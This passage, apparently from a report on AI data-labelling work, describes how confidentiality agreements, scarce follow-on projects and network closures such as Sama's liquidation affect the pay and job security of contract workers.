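The networks don't seem to offer anything close to this. When a project ends, Mercor's managers often post links to other projects, but thousands of people apply for them. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three.

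Workers also struggle to show a new employer that they do careful work, because confidentiality agreements stop them naming the developer or describing their tasks in any detail. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this keeps pay down because people can't prove what they have done. The secrecy also gives workers less reason to do more than pass the checks on their current project.

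A network can also close, and its workers' records are then lost. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama, a data-labelling company that once worked for Meta and OpenAI, told creditors it was liquidating and blamed lawsuits.

Some workers still earn a lot. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists earning $150 an hour or more, though it describes even them as expendable. Workers who earn this much have a strong reason to avoid dismissal, but only while they expect the work to last.
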